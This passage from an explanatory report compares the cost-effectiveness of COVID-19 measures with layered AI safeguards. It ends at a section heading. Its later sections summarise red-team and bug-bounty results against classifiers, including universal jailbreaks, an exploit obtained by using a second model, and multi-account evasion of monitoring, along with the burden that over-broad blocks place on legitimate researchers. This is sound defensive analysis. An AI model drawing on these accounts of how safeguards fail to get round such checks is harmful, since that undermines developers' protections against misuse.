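| Suppression | $2,600 | $12,500 |
| Elimination | $4,500 | $6,900 |

The case for elimination or suppression depends on the harm from an average infection, including the risk of death. Plank and colleagues found that, for reproduction numbers above 1.5, mitigation was cheapest when an infection cost less than about $8,500. Above that cost, elimination or suppression was cheaper. They put the cost of a COVID-19 infection in New Zealand in 2020 at $6,500 to $12,000, close to or above the threshold. For a mild but very contagious disease, with a cost per infection of $2,000 and a reproduction number of 3, the best mitigation policy was to impose no general restrictions, because small ones would hardly change the number of infections and large ones would cost too much.

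Elimination is affordable in this model because strict measures work quickly. The cheapest response to an outbreak cuts activity to about a third of normal. Combined with tracing, this lowers the reproduction number from 3 to about 0.25. Irons and Raftery thought the US measures could lower it to 1.14 at best, and at that level the government pays for restrictions month after month without eliminating the virus. This difference in what strict measures can achieve explains much of the disagreement between the two studies.

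Plank and colleagues acknowledge that New Zealand also had advantages few countries share: it is remote and has no land borders. They think elimination would probably have been infeasible or too expensive where the virus had already spread widely undetected, as in the US and the UK in early 2020. Their totals leave out the cost of stopping a large first outbreak, which in New Zealand took 49 days of national stay-at-home orders and 26 days of milder restrictions. They also leave out the effects on education and mental health.

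One argument for starting with strict measures holds even when the estimates are poor. A government can usually switch from elimination to mitigation, but it can rarely switch back once the virus is widespread. However, if elimination fails before a vaccine arrives, the country pays for both strategies.

### How long the restriction has to last

The cost of elimination or suppression grows every day, while the harm from an uncontrolled epidemic mostly stops growing once most people have been infected. Without any measures, 94% of people in the town of 100,000 are infected. If each infection costs $6,000, the total is about $5,600 per person. Elimination at $11.50 per person per day reaches that total after 16 months. Good mitigation would do better than no control, so the break-even point comes sooner than that. If a vaccine is likely before then, keeping the virus out is cheaper. If a vaccine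 may take five years, elimination is a poor choice unless infections are far more harmful than assumed here. The same reasoning supports restricting an AI model's release for long enough to repair the software it could be used to attack.

A vaccine ends the need for restrictions, but a closure that merely postpones infections may achieve little. In the Oslo model, the epidemic rebounds if schools reopen too soon, and at a reproduction number of 1.5 they have to stay closed for at least three or four weeks to avoid restarting it. Closing secondary schools for six weeks costs slightly less than not closing them, because it prevents so much illness. Each further week buys less:

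| Additional week of secondary school closure | Cost per additional QALY |
|---|---|
| Seventh | $3,648 |
| Eighth | $28,929 |
| Ninth | $77,819 |
| Tenth | $187,991 |

Modellers disagree about the best length. *Simulating school closure policies for cost effective pandemic decision making*, by Araz, Damien and colleagues (2012), treated both transmissibility and severity as uncertain. According to Xue and colleagues, the paper favoured early closures of 12 to 24 weeks for less contagious viruses, and found that a 12-week closure would have been cost-effective even in 2009. Doohan and colleagues, whose more recent model does count lost learning, usually found it better to close schools and businesses in response to the state of the epidemic than to keep schools shut for long periods. In their model, strict closures are more likely to minimise total losses when the disease is severe, the country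 is rich and the value placed on a year of life is high.

### When cheaper measures are missing or fail

Cheap measures such as contact tracing also have limits. Tracing works best while cases are few. In one COVID-19 simulation described in *Lessons from past pandemics*, tracers had a better than even chance of controlling an outbreak that began with five cases, even if they missed many contacts, but a much lower chance if it began with 40. With a reproduction number of 2.5, they had to find and isolate 80% of contacts. The UK spent £10 billion on testing and tracing, and the reviewers doubt that it worked. A planner who assumes that tracing will work as well in a large epidemic as in a small one will reject closures too readily.

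Irons and Raftery expect masks, testing and tracing to remain cost-effective in both mild and severe pandemics. The case for a broad closure is strongest when the disease is severe but not yet widespread, a remedy is close, and cheaper measures are unavailable or too weak. The US never met all of these conditions at once in 2020. In March, masks and tests were scarce, but the virus was already spreading undetected and a vaccine was at least nine months away. By November, a vaccine was close, but infections were widespread and masks and tests were much easier to get.

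## How well the effect of each pandemic measure is known

A cost-effectiveness result can be no more certain than the estimate of the measure's effect. Irons and Raftery estimate with fair confidence that all 11 measures together cut the reproduction number by 50% (95% interval 38.5% to 59.3%), but their estimates for individual measures are much less certain. Their interval for school closure, for example, runs from 1.5% to 20.2%. Other researchers' results for school closure in 2020 range from no detectable effect to a cut of 67%.

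### Why it is hard to isolate one measure

Governments introduced many measures within days of one another. Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, point out that if every country had introduced the same set on the same day, no analysis could have separated the measures' effects. They studied 41 countries from January to May 2020 and relied on differences in timing. For an average pair of measures, their data contain 504 country-days (one country on one day) when only one of the two was in force.

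That was not enough to separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities, because most of the countries closed both at almost the same time. Brauner and colleagues' estimate of 38% is therefore for closing both. Stay-at-home orders nearly always came when all the other measures were already in place, so Brauner and colleagues estimated only what such an order added, which was 13%. Studies that counted several other measures as part of a "lockdown" estimated a far larger effect. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 in Europe in 2020* adds that a measure may look weak simply because it came late.

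People also changed their behaviour without waiting for orders. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Phase-wise evaluation and optimization of non-pharmaceutical interventions* that recent changes in the reproduction number helped to predict how often Californians visited non-essential venues, though the pattern faded once vaccines were available. Governments tended to tighten the rules at the same times, when infections were high, so Irons and Raftery's regression includes a term for voluntary caution.

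Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters in *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19*. They applied three methods to the same data, from the 500 US counties with the most infections between March and August 2020. One was Brauner's model, which makes no explicit allowance for voluntary caution. The other two were versions of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in transmission in counties that adopted a measure with the change over the same days in counties that did not. This comparison cancels out any caution that spread through all the counties at once.

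School closure cut transmission by 67% in Brauner's model but had no statistically significant effect in the other two models. Stay-at-home orders had no significant effect in Brauner's model but cut transmission by 7% and 17% in the other two. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 67% partly reflects how the model handles the order in which measures were introduced. But the lack of a significant effect in the other models doesn't prove that closures did nothing. Almost every US state closed its schools within about two weeks in March 2020, which left few counties with open schools to compare. News of closures elsewhere may also have alarmed people there, shrinking the difference between counties with open and closed schools.

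Alarm of this kind makes it unclear what should count as the effect of a measure. Brauner and colleagues could not tell whether school closures prevented infections in classrooms or because parents took them as a sign that the situation was serious. Irons and Raftery deliberately include such responses, since a governor choosing a policy cares about its whole effect. Including them is reasonable for a single decision, but people probably respond less to a warning when it is repeated. An estimate from March 2020, when closing the schools was itself alarming news, is a poor guide to the effect of closing them in November.

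Adherence to the measures also varied. Lim, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Similar Policies Resulted In Different COVID-19 Outcomes*, found that deaths per person differed more than a hundredfold between countries in the first two years of the pandemic, although most adopted similar measures. The strictness of the rules explained little of the difference. A summary from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health attributes most of it to how sensitive societies were to the threat, how quickly they responded and how willing people were to follow safety recommendations. Irons and Raftery estimate the effect of the stated policy, regardless of whether people complied. Their 19% estimate for mask mandates is an average for Americans in 2020, and the same law could have a much larger or smaller effect elsewhere.

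### Why estimates of the total range from 50% to 82%

Irons and Raftery compare their total with four others. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, used deaths to estimate how many people had been infected several weeks earlier. Banholzer and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections*, and Brauner and colleagues studied the first wave, while Sharma and colleagues studied the second. Irons and Raftery quote 81% for Flaxman and colleagues, but that is the estimated effect of lockdown alone. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* gives Flaxman and colleagues' estimate for all the measures combined as 82%.

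| Study | Places and period | Cut in transmission from all measures (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaxman and colleagues | 11 European countries, spring 2020 | 82% |
| Brauner and colleagues | 41 countries, mostly European, January–May 2020 | 77% (67–85%) |
| Banholzer and colleagues | 20 countries, first wave | 67% (64–71%) |
| Sharma and colleagues | Europe, second wave | 66% (61–69%) |
| Irons and Raftery | 50 US states, 2020 | 50% (38.5–59.3%) |

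A 50% cut in transmission leaves more than two and a half times as much transmission as an 82% cut. An 82% cut would lower Irons and Raftery's starting reproduction number from 2.3 to 0.41, and the outbreak would shrink quickly. With their own estimate of the cut, the number would fall only to 1.14.

Irons and Raftery suggest that voluntary caution may account for the gap, since none of the other four studies controlled for it. They write that adding its effect to their own total brings them close to the higher estimates. With the average effect they report, 11.2%, it doesn't get them very far:

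$$1 - (1 - 0.50)\times(1 - 0.112) \approx 0.56$$

Voluntary caution would have had to cut transmission by 54% by itself to reach Brauner's 77%. People may well have been more frightened in the spring than on average over the year, which would explain some of the gap with the first-wave studies. But voluntary caution would still have had to cut transmission by 32% to match Sharma's 66% for the second wave.

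The 50% may include some voluntary caution. Irons and Raftery track fear only within a person's own state, so their measure would miss someone in Montana who stayed home because of the news from New York. Much of the fear was national. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' analysis of how much time people spent at home, the rules in force accounted for 22% of the variation, and adding a daily trend common to all 500 counties raised that to 66%.

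Their other explanation is that the places differed. European countries may have had stricter rules or better adherence. They also started from higher reproduction numbers, between 3.3 and 3.8, perhaps because people there mixed more. If so, both sets of estimates could be right for the places they describe. A government that can expect the European totals has more reason to consider a short, strict lockdown than the US results suggest.

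### Estimates for single measures

For individual measures the disagreement is wider. Irons and Raftery collected these estimates of the cut in transmission, with 95% intervals:

| Measure | Brauner, first wave | Banholzer, first wave | Sharma, second wave | Irons and Raftery, US 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School closure | 38% (16 to 54) | 17% (−2 to 36) | 7% (4 to 10) | 8.2% (1.5 to 20.2) |
| Business or workplace closure | 27% (−3 to 49) | 18% (−4 to 40) | 35% (29 to 41) | 5.3% (0.9 to 12.5) |
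| Limits on gatherings | 42% (17 to 60) | 37% (21 to 50) | 26% (18 to 32) | 1.9% (0.3 to 5.7) |
| Stay-at-home order | 13% (−5 to 31) | 4% (−6 to 17) | – | 6.1% (1.2 to 14.1) |
| Mask mandate | – | – | 12% (7 to 17) | 19.0% (6.1 to 28.5) |

Limits on gatherings rank first in both first-wave studies and close to last in Irons and Raftery's. Studies confined to the US disagree too. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19 in USA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied Flaxman's model to the first wave in 42 states and ranked school closure first, with stay-at-home orders close behind. Zhou and colleagues, who did not include school closure, emphasised emergency declarations, masks and closing bars.

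Averaging results across studies doesn't establish how effective each measure was. *The methodologies to assess the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions during COVID-19* reports that each existing meta-analysis covers a different subset of the studies because the studies' methods vary so much.

Irons and Raftery constrained every effect to be zero or protective, so the fact that all the intervals in the last column of the table lie above zero isn't evidence that every measure worked. Brauner's and Banholzer's models allowed for harmful effects, and several of their intervals extend below zero. A rule could backfire, for instance if closing bars moved parties into people's homes. Irons and Raftery defend the constraint by citing many studies in which measures reduced transmission, and it is probably sensible for most measures.

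However, it also pushes up the estimates for weak measures. Suppose a measure does nothing, and the data give an estimate of zero with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Ruling out negative effects raises the central estimate to 3.4%, with an interval from about 0.2% to 11%. Irons and Raftery's estimate for testing is similar, at 3.9% with an interval from 0.6% to 12.3%, so it is weak evidence that testing worked.

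### The case that the data show nothing consistent

Eran Bendavid and Chirag Patel doubted that analysts could learn much from these data. For a 2024 paper in *Science Advances*, they ran nearly 100,000 regressions of epidemic outcomes on national policies. They varied the policy, the period, the outcome, the delay before the policy could take effect and whether they adjusted for fixed differences between countries. The estimated effects were rarely significant, could be helpful or harmful, and followed no clear pattern. In their commentary, *100,000 models show that not much was learned*, they write that they had been optimistic about finding some policies that consistently helped.

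Goldhaber-Fiebert (2024), in *Analysis of Potential Biases and Validity of Studies Using Multiverse Approaches*, replied that counting models is the wrong test because most possible models may be wrong in the same direction. He simulated 2,500 models of a policy that works. About 4% were close to the truth, and the rest had a bias that made the policy look harmful. With the settings in his code, only about 6% of all the models would show a benefit.

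This shows that such an error is possible, not that Bendavid and Patel made it. His more specific criticisms are stronger. About 3,000 of their regressions estimated the effect of vaccine policy in 2020, and the estimated effect was harmful in 79% of them. Hardly anyone had received a vaccine that year, so something other than vaccines must have produced that result.

They also used national averages, although the first wave's peaks in different US states were spread over ten weeks. And they allowed only two or four weeks for a policy to affect the outcomes. In Irons and Raftery's model, deaths occur 21 days after infection on average, so most deaths two weeks after a policy begins come from infections that preceded it.

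Irons and Raftery avoid the last two problems by modelling the delays and analysing each state separately. But Goldhaber-Fiebert also objects that people carry infections across borders, and Irons and Raftery's analysis doesn't avoid this problem. A strict state with a lax neighbour will keep importing cases, so its measures will look less effective than they are.

Other sceptical findings concern lockdowns. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* cites an estimate by Herby and colleagues that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 mortality by only 2.0–3.2%. It also cites Haug and colleagues, who analysed 6,068 measures in 79 territories and found that less disruptive measures can work as well as lockdowns.

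The response as a whole may still have achieved a lot. Atkeson and Kissler (2024), in *The impact of vaccines and behavior on US cumulative deaths from COVID-19*, estimate that changes in behaviour, followed by vaccines, prevented close to 800,000 US deaths over four years. They count public and private changes in behaviour together, so the estimate doesn't separate the effect of government measures from that of people's own caution.

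### What the mask trials measured

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because it assigns the measure at random. *Non-pharmaceutical interventions to reduce COVID-19 transmission in the UK* notes that such trials can be infeasible or unethical in a pandemic, and that most of the evidence is observational. Masks are the main measure for which there is evidence from randomised trials.

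In the largest trial, Abaluck and colleagues studied some 340,000 adults in about 600 villages in Bangladesh. In half the villages, they gave out free masks and encouraged people to wear them. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic COVID-19 confirmed by a blood test fell by about 9%. Chikina, Pegden and Recht objected that the two groups had almost the same number of such cases, 1,106 in the villages that didn't get free masks and 1,086 in those that did. The rates differ because the mask group was larger, and the staff who enrolled households knew which villages were getting masks.

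The 2023 update of a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, pooled this trial with others, many of them on influenza. It concluded that wearing masks in the community probably makes little or no difference to flu-like or COVID-like illness. The central estimate was a 5% reduction, with an interval from a 16% reduction to a 9% increase. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, later said that the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of infection, and that its results were inconclusive. She said it was inaccurate to take the review as proof that masks don't work, as commentators had done.

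The Bangladeshi mask trial and regressions on mask mandates measure different things. The trial gave out and promoted masks, but most people in the villages that received them still didn't wear them properly, so it measured the effect of about 29 more people in every hundred wearing a mask. A regression on mandates measures what happened after a law took effect, which depends on how many people already wore masks, how many more started because of the law, and what else changed at the same time. The trial also counted symptomatic cases over a few months, whereas the regression estimates the reproduction number, whose effect on cases compounds with each round of infection.

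A crude comparison still suggests that 19% is high for a mandate. If the effect in Bangladesh grew in proportion to mask-wearing, a mandate would have to get nearly 60 more people in every hundred to wear masks to cut infections by 19%. Few mandates could do that where many people already wore masks. Either masks work better than the trial suggests, or the regression's estimate for mandates includes the effect of other precautions that people took at the same time.

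### Which cost results survive

The case against long school closures is stronger if closures saved fewer lives than Irons and Raftery estimated. The lost learning would still cost $2 trillion, so halving the number of lives saved would double the cost per life saved, from $25.9 million to about $52 million. Ruling out harmful effects in advance also favours closures, but they still fail the cost-effectiveness test.

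A larger effect on transmission would weaken the case against closing schools. Judging very roughly from the study's intervals, closure would have to cut transmission by about 17% to be worth its cost at the high value of a death, and by considerably more at the baseline value. Banholzer's central estimate is 17% and Brauner's is 38%, but both come from the first wave, neither controls for voluntary caution, and Brauner's includes universities. They also apply mainly to the first 16 weeks of closure, which lasted until early July and for which Irons and Raftery count no learning loss. Sharma's estimate of 7%, slightly below Irons and Raftery's, is the better guide for the autumn.

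Masks are worth their cost even if their effect is far smaller than 19%. At Irons and Raftery's prices, a year of masks for everyone costs about $38 billion, and an average infection costs about $38,000. A mandate therefore pays for itself if it prevents about a million infections, less than 2% of those that occurred in 2020. If masks have no effect, a possibility within Cochrane's interval, the money is wasted, but $38 billion is small compared with the other costs of the pandemic.

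The distancing package costs about $1,400 per person for a full year and would have to prevent about 12 million infections, a fifth of the 2020 total. That leaves much less room for error. However, the European estimates for limits on gatherings suggest that Irons and Raftery may have underestimated the effect of distancing. Their central estimates for masks and distancing are almost identical, and the evidence is too weak to show which had the larger effect.

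## Tests of layered AI safeguards and what they cost users

The effect of an AI classifier is easier to measure than the effect of a mask mandate. A developer can run the same attacks on the same model with the classifier on and then off, whereas a study of a mandate has to separate its effect from the precautions people took voluntarily. But these tests measure the share of attacks stopped, not the harm prevented, and the results depend on who attacked and how long they kept trying. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which tests its own products or pays others to test them.

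Anthropic offers its most capable model under two names (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos is the same model with some of those safeguards lifted for vetted users. The first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out in June 2026, followed by version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November.

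### Training data and refusals

The earliest layer is filtering hazardous material out of the training data. Because this happens before anyone uses the model, it doesn't require judging users' intentions. Some of the protection remains even after a developer publishes the model's weights, when classifiers and monitoring no longer apply.

Filtering training data burdens people whose legitimate work needs the missing material, and in biology, useful and dangerous knowledge are hard to separate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A model trained without text on such toxins would have been little help to them. Filtering also cannot remove what a capable model can infer from the remaining material. It is harder to undo than a classifier, which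 Anthropic can lift for a vetted laboratory without changing the model, because restoring missing knowledge would take more training.

Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports a test of clearly harmful requests in seven languages, with the classifiers off. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them on its own and 99.53% with the standing instructions used on Anthropic's consumer website, so the instructions cut harmful responses by about nine-tenths. They also raised the refusal rate on a matching set of sensitive but legitimate requests from zero to 0.34%.

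(The grading was strict. Many of the answers that failed discouraged drug use but included procedural detail anyway.)

The trade-off is sometimes less favourable. In Anthropic's tests on cyber-related coding requests, Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier 2026 model, refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

Refusal training mostly stops people who ask directly. It does much less against people who try to get around it, which is why Anthropic built its classifiers.

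### What the classifiers stop

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, which they called a constitution, and had a language model generate examples of both kinds. They used these examples to train one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. On a set of deliberate attacks that were not in their training data, the classifiers raised the model's refusal rate from 14% to over 95%. They also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%.

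Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack a guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But they were attacking a prototype that refused many more harmless requests than the later version. The 0.38% figure comes from that later version, which Sharma and colleagues tested automatically, so no single system had achieved both results. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

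The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), came a year later and used two stages. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, checks every exchange as the model writes. It reuses calculations the model has already made, so it adds almost no computation. When the probe's score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a second classifier evaluates the request and the answer together, and the system uses a weighted combination of the two scores to decide whether to block.

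Cunningham and colleagues tested this system alongside a rebuilt version of the first generation and two designs in between. They counted a serious weakness whenever an attack got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
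|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is the lower computing cost. If the first generation added about 24% to the cost of running a model, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

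Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests. Measured against the rebuilt first generation, they fell by only about a third, and both designs in between had slightly lower refusal rates. Still, 0.05% is only 500 refusals per million requests, and some of those requests presumably deserved refusal.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because it rests on a single discovered weakness. At the first generation's rate, testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Paid volunteers are also not the most dangerous attackers. According to a footnote, expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system using substantial effort and automated tools, which nobody in the programme had done.

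An attack that gets through may still produce a worse answer. On a set of difficult science questions, an unguarded model answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally. Its accuracy fell to 49% and 32.3% under two attacks of the kind that had defeated the first generation. Cunningham and colleagues find this only somewhat reassuring, because the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find approaches that reduce accuracy less.

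Outside testers later attacked the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1, which use the same two-stage design. According to Anthropic's system card, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and made 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, the testers got one with help from a second, less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well on their own. Another company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing usable as a weapon. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan got useful information on two of 100 dual-use questions, which have both harmless and harmful applications, and on none of 100 harmful ones.

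These are good results, but zero successes in 100 is still consistent with a true rate of 3%. A determined group could also spend much longer than 74 hours.

### Whom the classifiers burden

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from classifiers that covered a narrow subject and guarded a less capable model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 safeguards that cover much more. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that these safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests. But at 0.05% per request, a session would need about 100 requests to have a 5% chance of triggering a block.

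Anthropic calls this extra width a safety margin, and it gave Fable 5's cyber classifiers a larger one than earlier models had. It sorts cyber requests into four groups. The classifiers aim to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, in which a client hires someone to attack its own systems. They also block a large fraction of low-risk dual uses and, by mistake, some benign work such as debugging. Penetration testers therefore lose help with their ordinary work, although they have done nothing suspicious.

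Biologists lost more access, because Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. In August 2026 it retrained the biology classifier on a more detailed constitution, which cut blocks on biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Students and people with questions about their lab results benefited most. The classifier still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

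A safeguard on an open model therefore affected virologists much as an access restriction would. The 5% average doesn't show this, because the loss falls on a small group whose work may be unusually valuable. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that the launch quickly drew a backlash from AI researchers once they learned the safeguards would reroute such questions.

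On most of Anthropic's products, an older, less capable model answers blocked requests, so a user whose request is wrongly blocked loses only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. Developers who use the API may get no answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators had to choose between scoring a refusal as a failure and letting the older model answer. Anderljung and Hazell had warned that restrictions would make models harder for outsiders to examine, as this safeguard did.

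Rerouting also determines how much risk remains. With its safeguards off, the model behind Fable 5.1 built working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on a test version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic judges that with safeguards on, its performance on cyber tasks is nearly identical to that of Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over. The safeguard therefore limits an attacker to roughly the help that the older model already offers, which is also the right baseline for measuring uplift.

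Anthropic argues that releasing Fable 5 with broad blocks was better than holding it back until the safeguards improved, which would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months. The company had a commercial reason to release early, but its argument is sound as a comparison with delay. Engineers and historians could use the model at once, and virologists were no worse off than they would have been under a delay. Later updates also removed some of the burden. Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, and it lets everyone search for flaws in source code. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, where attackers benefit more.

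### Monitoring, bans and verified access

Classifiers check one exchange at a time, while account monitoring detects patterns across many exchanges after the fact and lets the developer close the accounts of people who repeatedly attempt misuse. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login details, and keeps rapid responses ready for new jailbreaks. For instance, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that after the government-ordered withdrawal of Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier that stops the technique behind the order "in over 99% of cases".

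Every user loses some privacy to monitoring, and wrongly banned users lose their accounts. Monitoring cannot take back answers people have already received, and a banned person may open another account or switch to another company's model. Developers also cannot test monitoring as precisely as a classifier, because nobody knows how many offenders it missed.

Unlike the other layers, verified access restores to vetted professionals some of the uses that the classifiers block. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two routes, a Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers and a Cyber Verification Program for security teams. In an earlier account of its manual vetting for users exempt from its weapons classifiers, Anthropic said it checked whether an organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its own systems.

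Vetted users have to complete paperwork, wait for access and give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps their Mythos data for 30 days for safety monitoring, though it is building a system that would run the checks within a customer's own infrastructure. The wait can be long. In August, two months after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic had promised biologists a route to its frontier capabilities but had not yet provided one. By September the life sciences programme covered Mythos 5.1, but the cyber programme did not yet. Vetting probably also favours established institutions over capable people working alone, and it cannot rule out misuse by an insider or by someone who steals the access.

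Where these programmes work, they change the comparison with a ban considerably, because the general public keeps nearly all of the model's value and the people who most need the blocked part have a way to get it. On one test of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervened.

### Whether the layers multiply

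Irons and Raftery assume that a measure cuts transmission by the same percentage whatever else is in force. Anthropic's system card allows a rough check of the same assumption for two AI layers, refusal training and the standing instructions. This table gives the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer:

| Model | Training alone | With instructions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 91% |
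| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 85% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 76% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 60% |

The last column shows that the effect of the instructions varies between models. The instructions may differ too, which could explain some of the variation. But Fable 5.1 has the worst score with training alone and almost the best with both layers, so testing only the first layer would have poorly predicted how well the two layers work together.

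The effect of two layers also depends on how the developer connects them. Suppose two independent classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of legitimate ones. If either can block a request, together they miss 1% of harmful requests and wrongly block about 2% of legitimate ones. If both must agree, they wrongly block 0.01% but miss 19%. The two-stage design is closer to the second arrangement because the second classifier never sees an exchange that the probe passes, so multiplying the two stages' miss rates would overstate the protection. The design works because the developer sets the probe to flag far more exchanges than the developer expects to block.

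Even when any one layer can block a request, the miss rates multiply only if the layers fail independently. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together let through 0.1%. If each layer still missed 10% but some requests defeated all three for a shared reason, more than 0.1% would get through, even if the layers failed independently on the rest.

| Layers | Harmful requests that get through |
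|---|---|
| Three, no shared weakness | 0.1% |
| Three, 1% of requests defeat all of them | 1.1% |
| Three, 5% of requests defeat all of them | 5.1% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer with the same weakness | 5.0% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer without it | 0.5% |

A shared weakness of 5% makes the protection about fifty times worse than the multiplied figure indicates. The value of a fourth layer then depends almost entirely on whether it shares that weakness. The two versions of this layer perform equally well when tested alone, but the one without the weakness prevents about fifty times as much additional misuse. Access restrictions fail for different reasons from classifiers, so a restriction that looks redundant beside three good safeguards may still add protection if those safeguards tend to fail together.

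Cunningham and colleagues provide some direct evidence on whether safeguards fail together. They ran their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers and compared the scores. Two classifiers, both made from language models, tended to rate the same exchanges as dangerous. The probe agreed with them less, although it was trained on the same kind of examples. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. They chose the weights on the same attacks that they used for the test, so the results slightly overstate how well the combinations work. Different kinds of safeguard therefore do fail somewhat differently, but the study gives no reason to assume that their failures are independent.

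Layers of safeguards can fail together even when a classifier judges correctly. When Sharma and colleagues ran a challenge on their prototype, one tester's apparent universal jailbreak was the result of an implementation error, which let a little more text through after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer. Any other layer that relied on the same mechanism to stop the text would have failed too.

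Persistence is a further problem. Someone with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, who makes 1,000 independent attempts, succeeds at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

This is where monitoring earns its place. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $d$ the chance that a failed attempt leads to a permanent ban. The chance of ever succeeding is then

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

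With $p$ at 0.1% and $d$ at only 1%, this comes to about 9%, however many attempts the person is willing to make. But if the person can open ten accounts in turn, the chance rises back to about 61%. Weak detection is enough when an account is hard to replace, but even fairly good detection achieves little against someone who can easily open new ones. Checking users' identities can therefore make monitoring more effective, even if it stops nobody by itself.

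Real attempts are not independent either. An approach that has failed 50 times will probably fail again, while one that works will probably keep working, for its inventor and for anyone who learns of it, until the developer notices and fixes the weakness. The number of serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, which Cunningham and colleagues report, is therefore a poor guide to harm unless we also know how many people use a weakness and for how long.

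### Differences between developers

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that the cost of defeating the safeguards on frontier models differs more than a hundredfold between models, so Anthropic's results do not describe the industry. A person whom one company blocks may switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards, which means that strong safeguards at one developer prevent less harm than its own tests suggest. Withholding a single model has the same limitation.

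Companies' published commitments do little to close the gap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score for the measures that companies promise to take against risks was 21%. The policies tended to commit companies to developing safeguards without specifying which ones. The scores cover only written commitments, and actual practice may be better or worse. A government that relies on layered safeguards instead of access restrictions would need to know that each developer has them and that they withstand attacks.

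## Trials and incident records of AI misuse

A classifier that stops 99% of dangerous requests prevents much harm only if the answers would have helped someone do much harm. The main evidence on whether they would comes from trials that compare what people can do with and without a model, and from developers' records of the misuse they detect.

### How an uplift trial works

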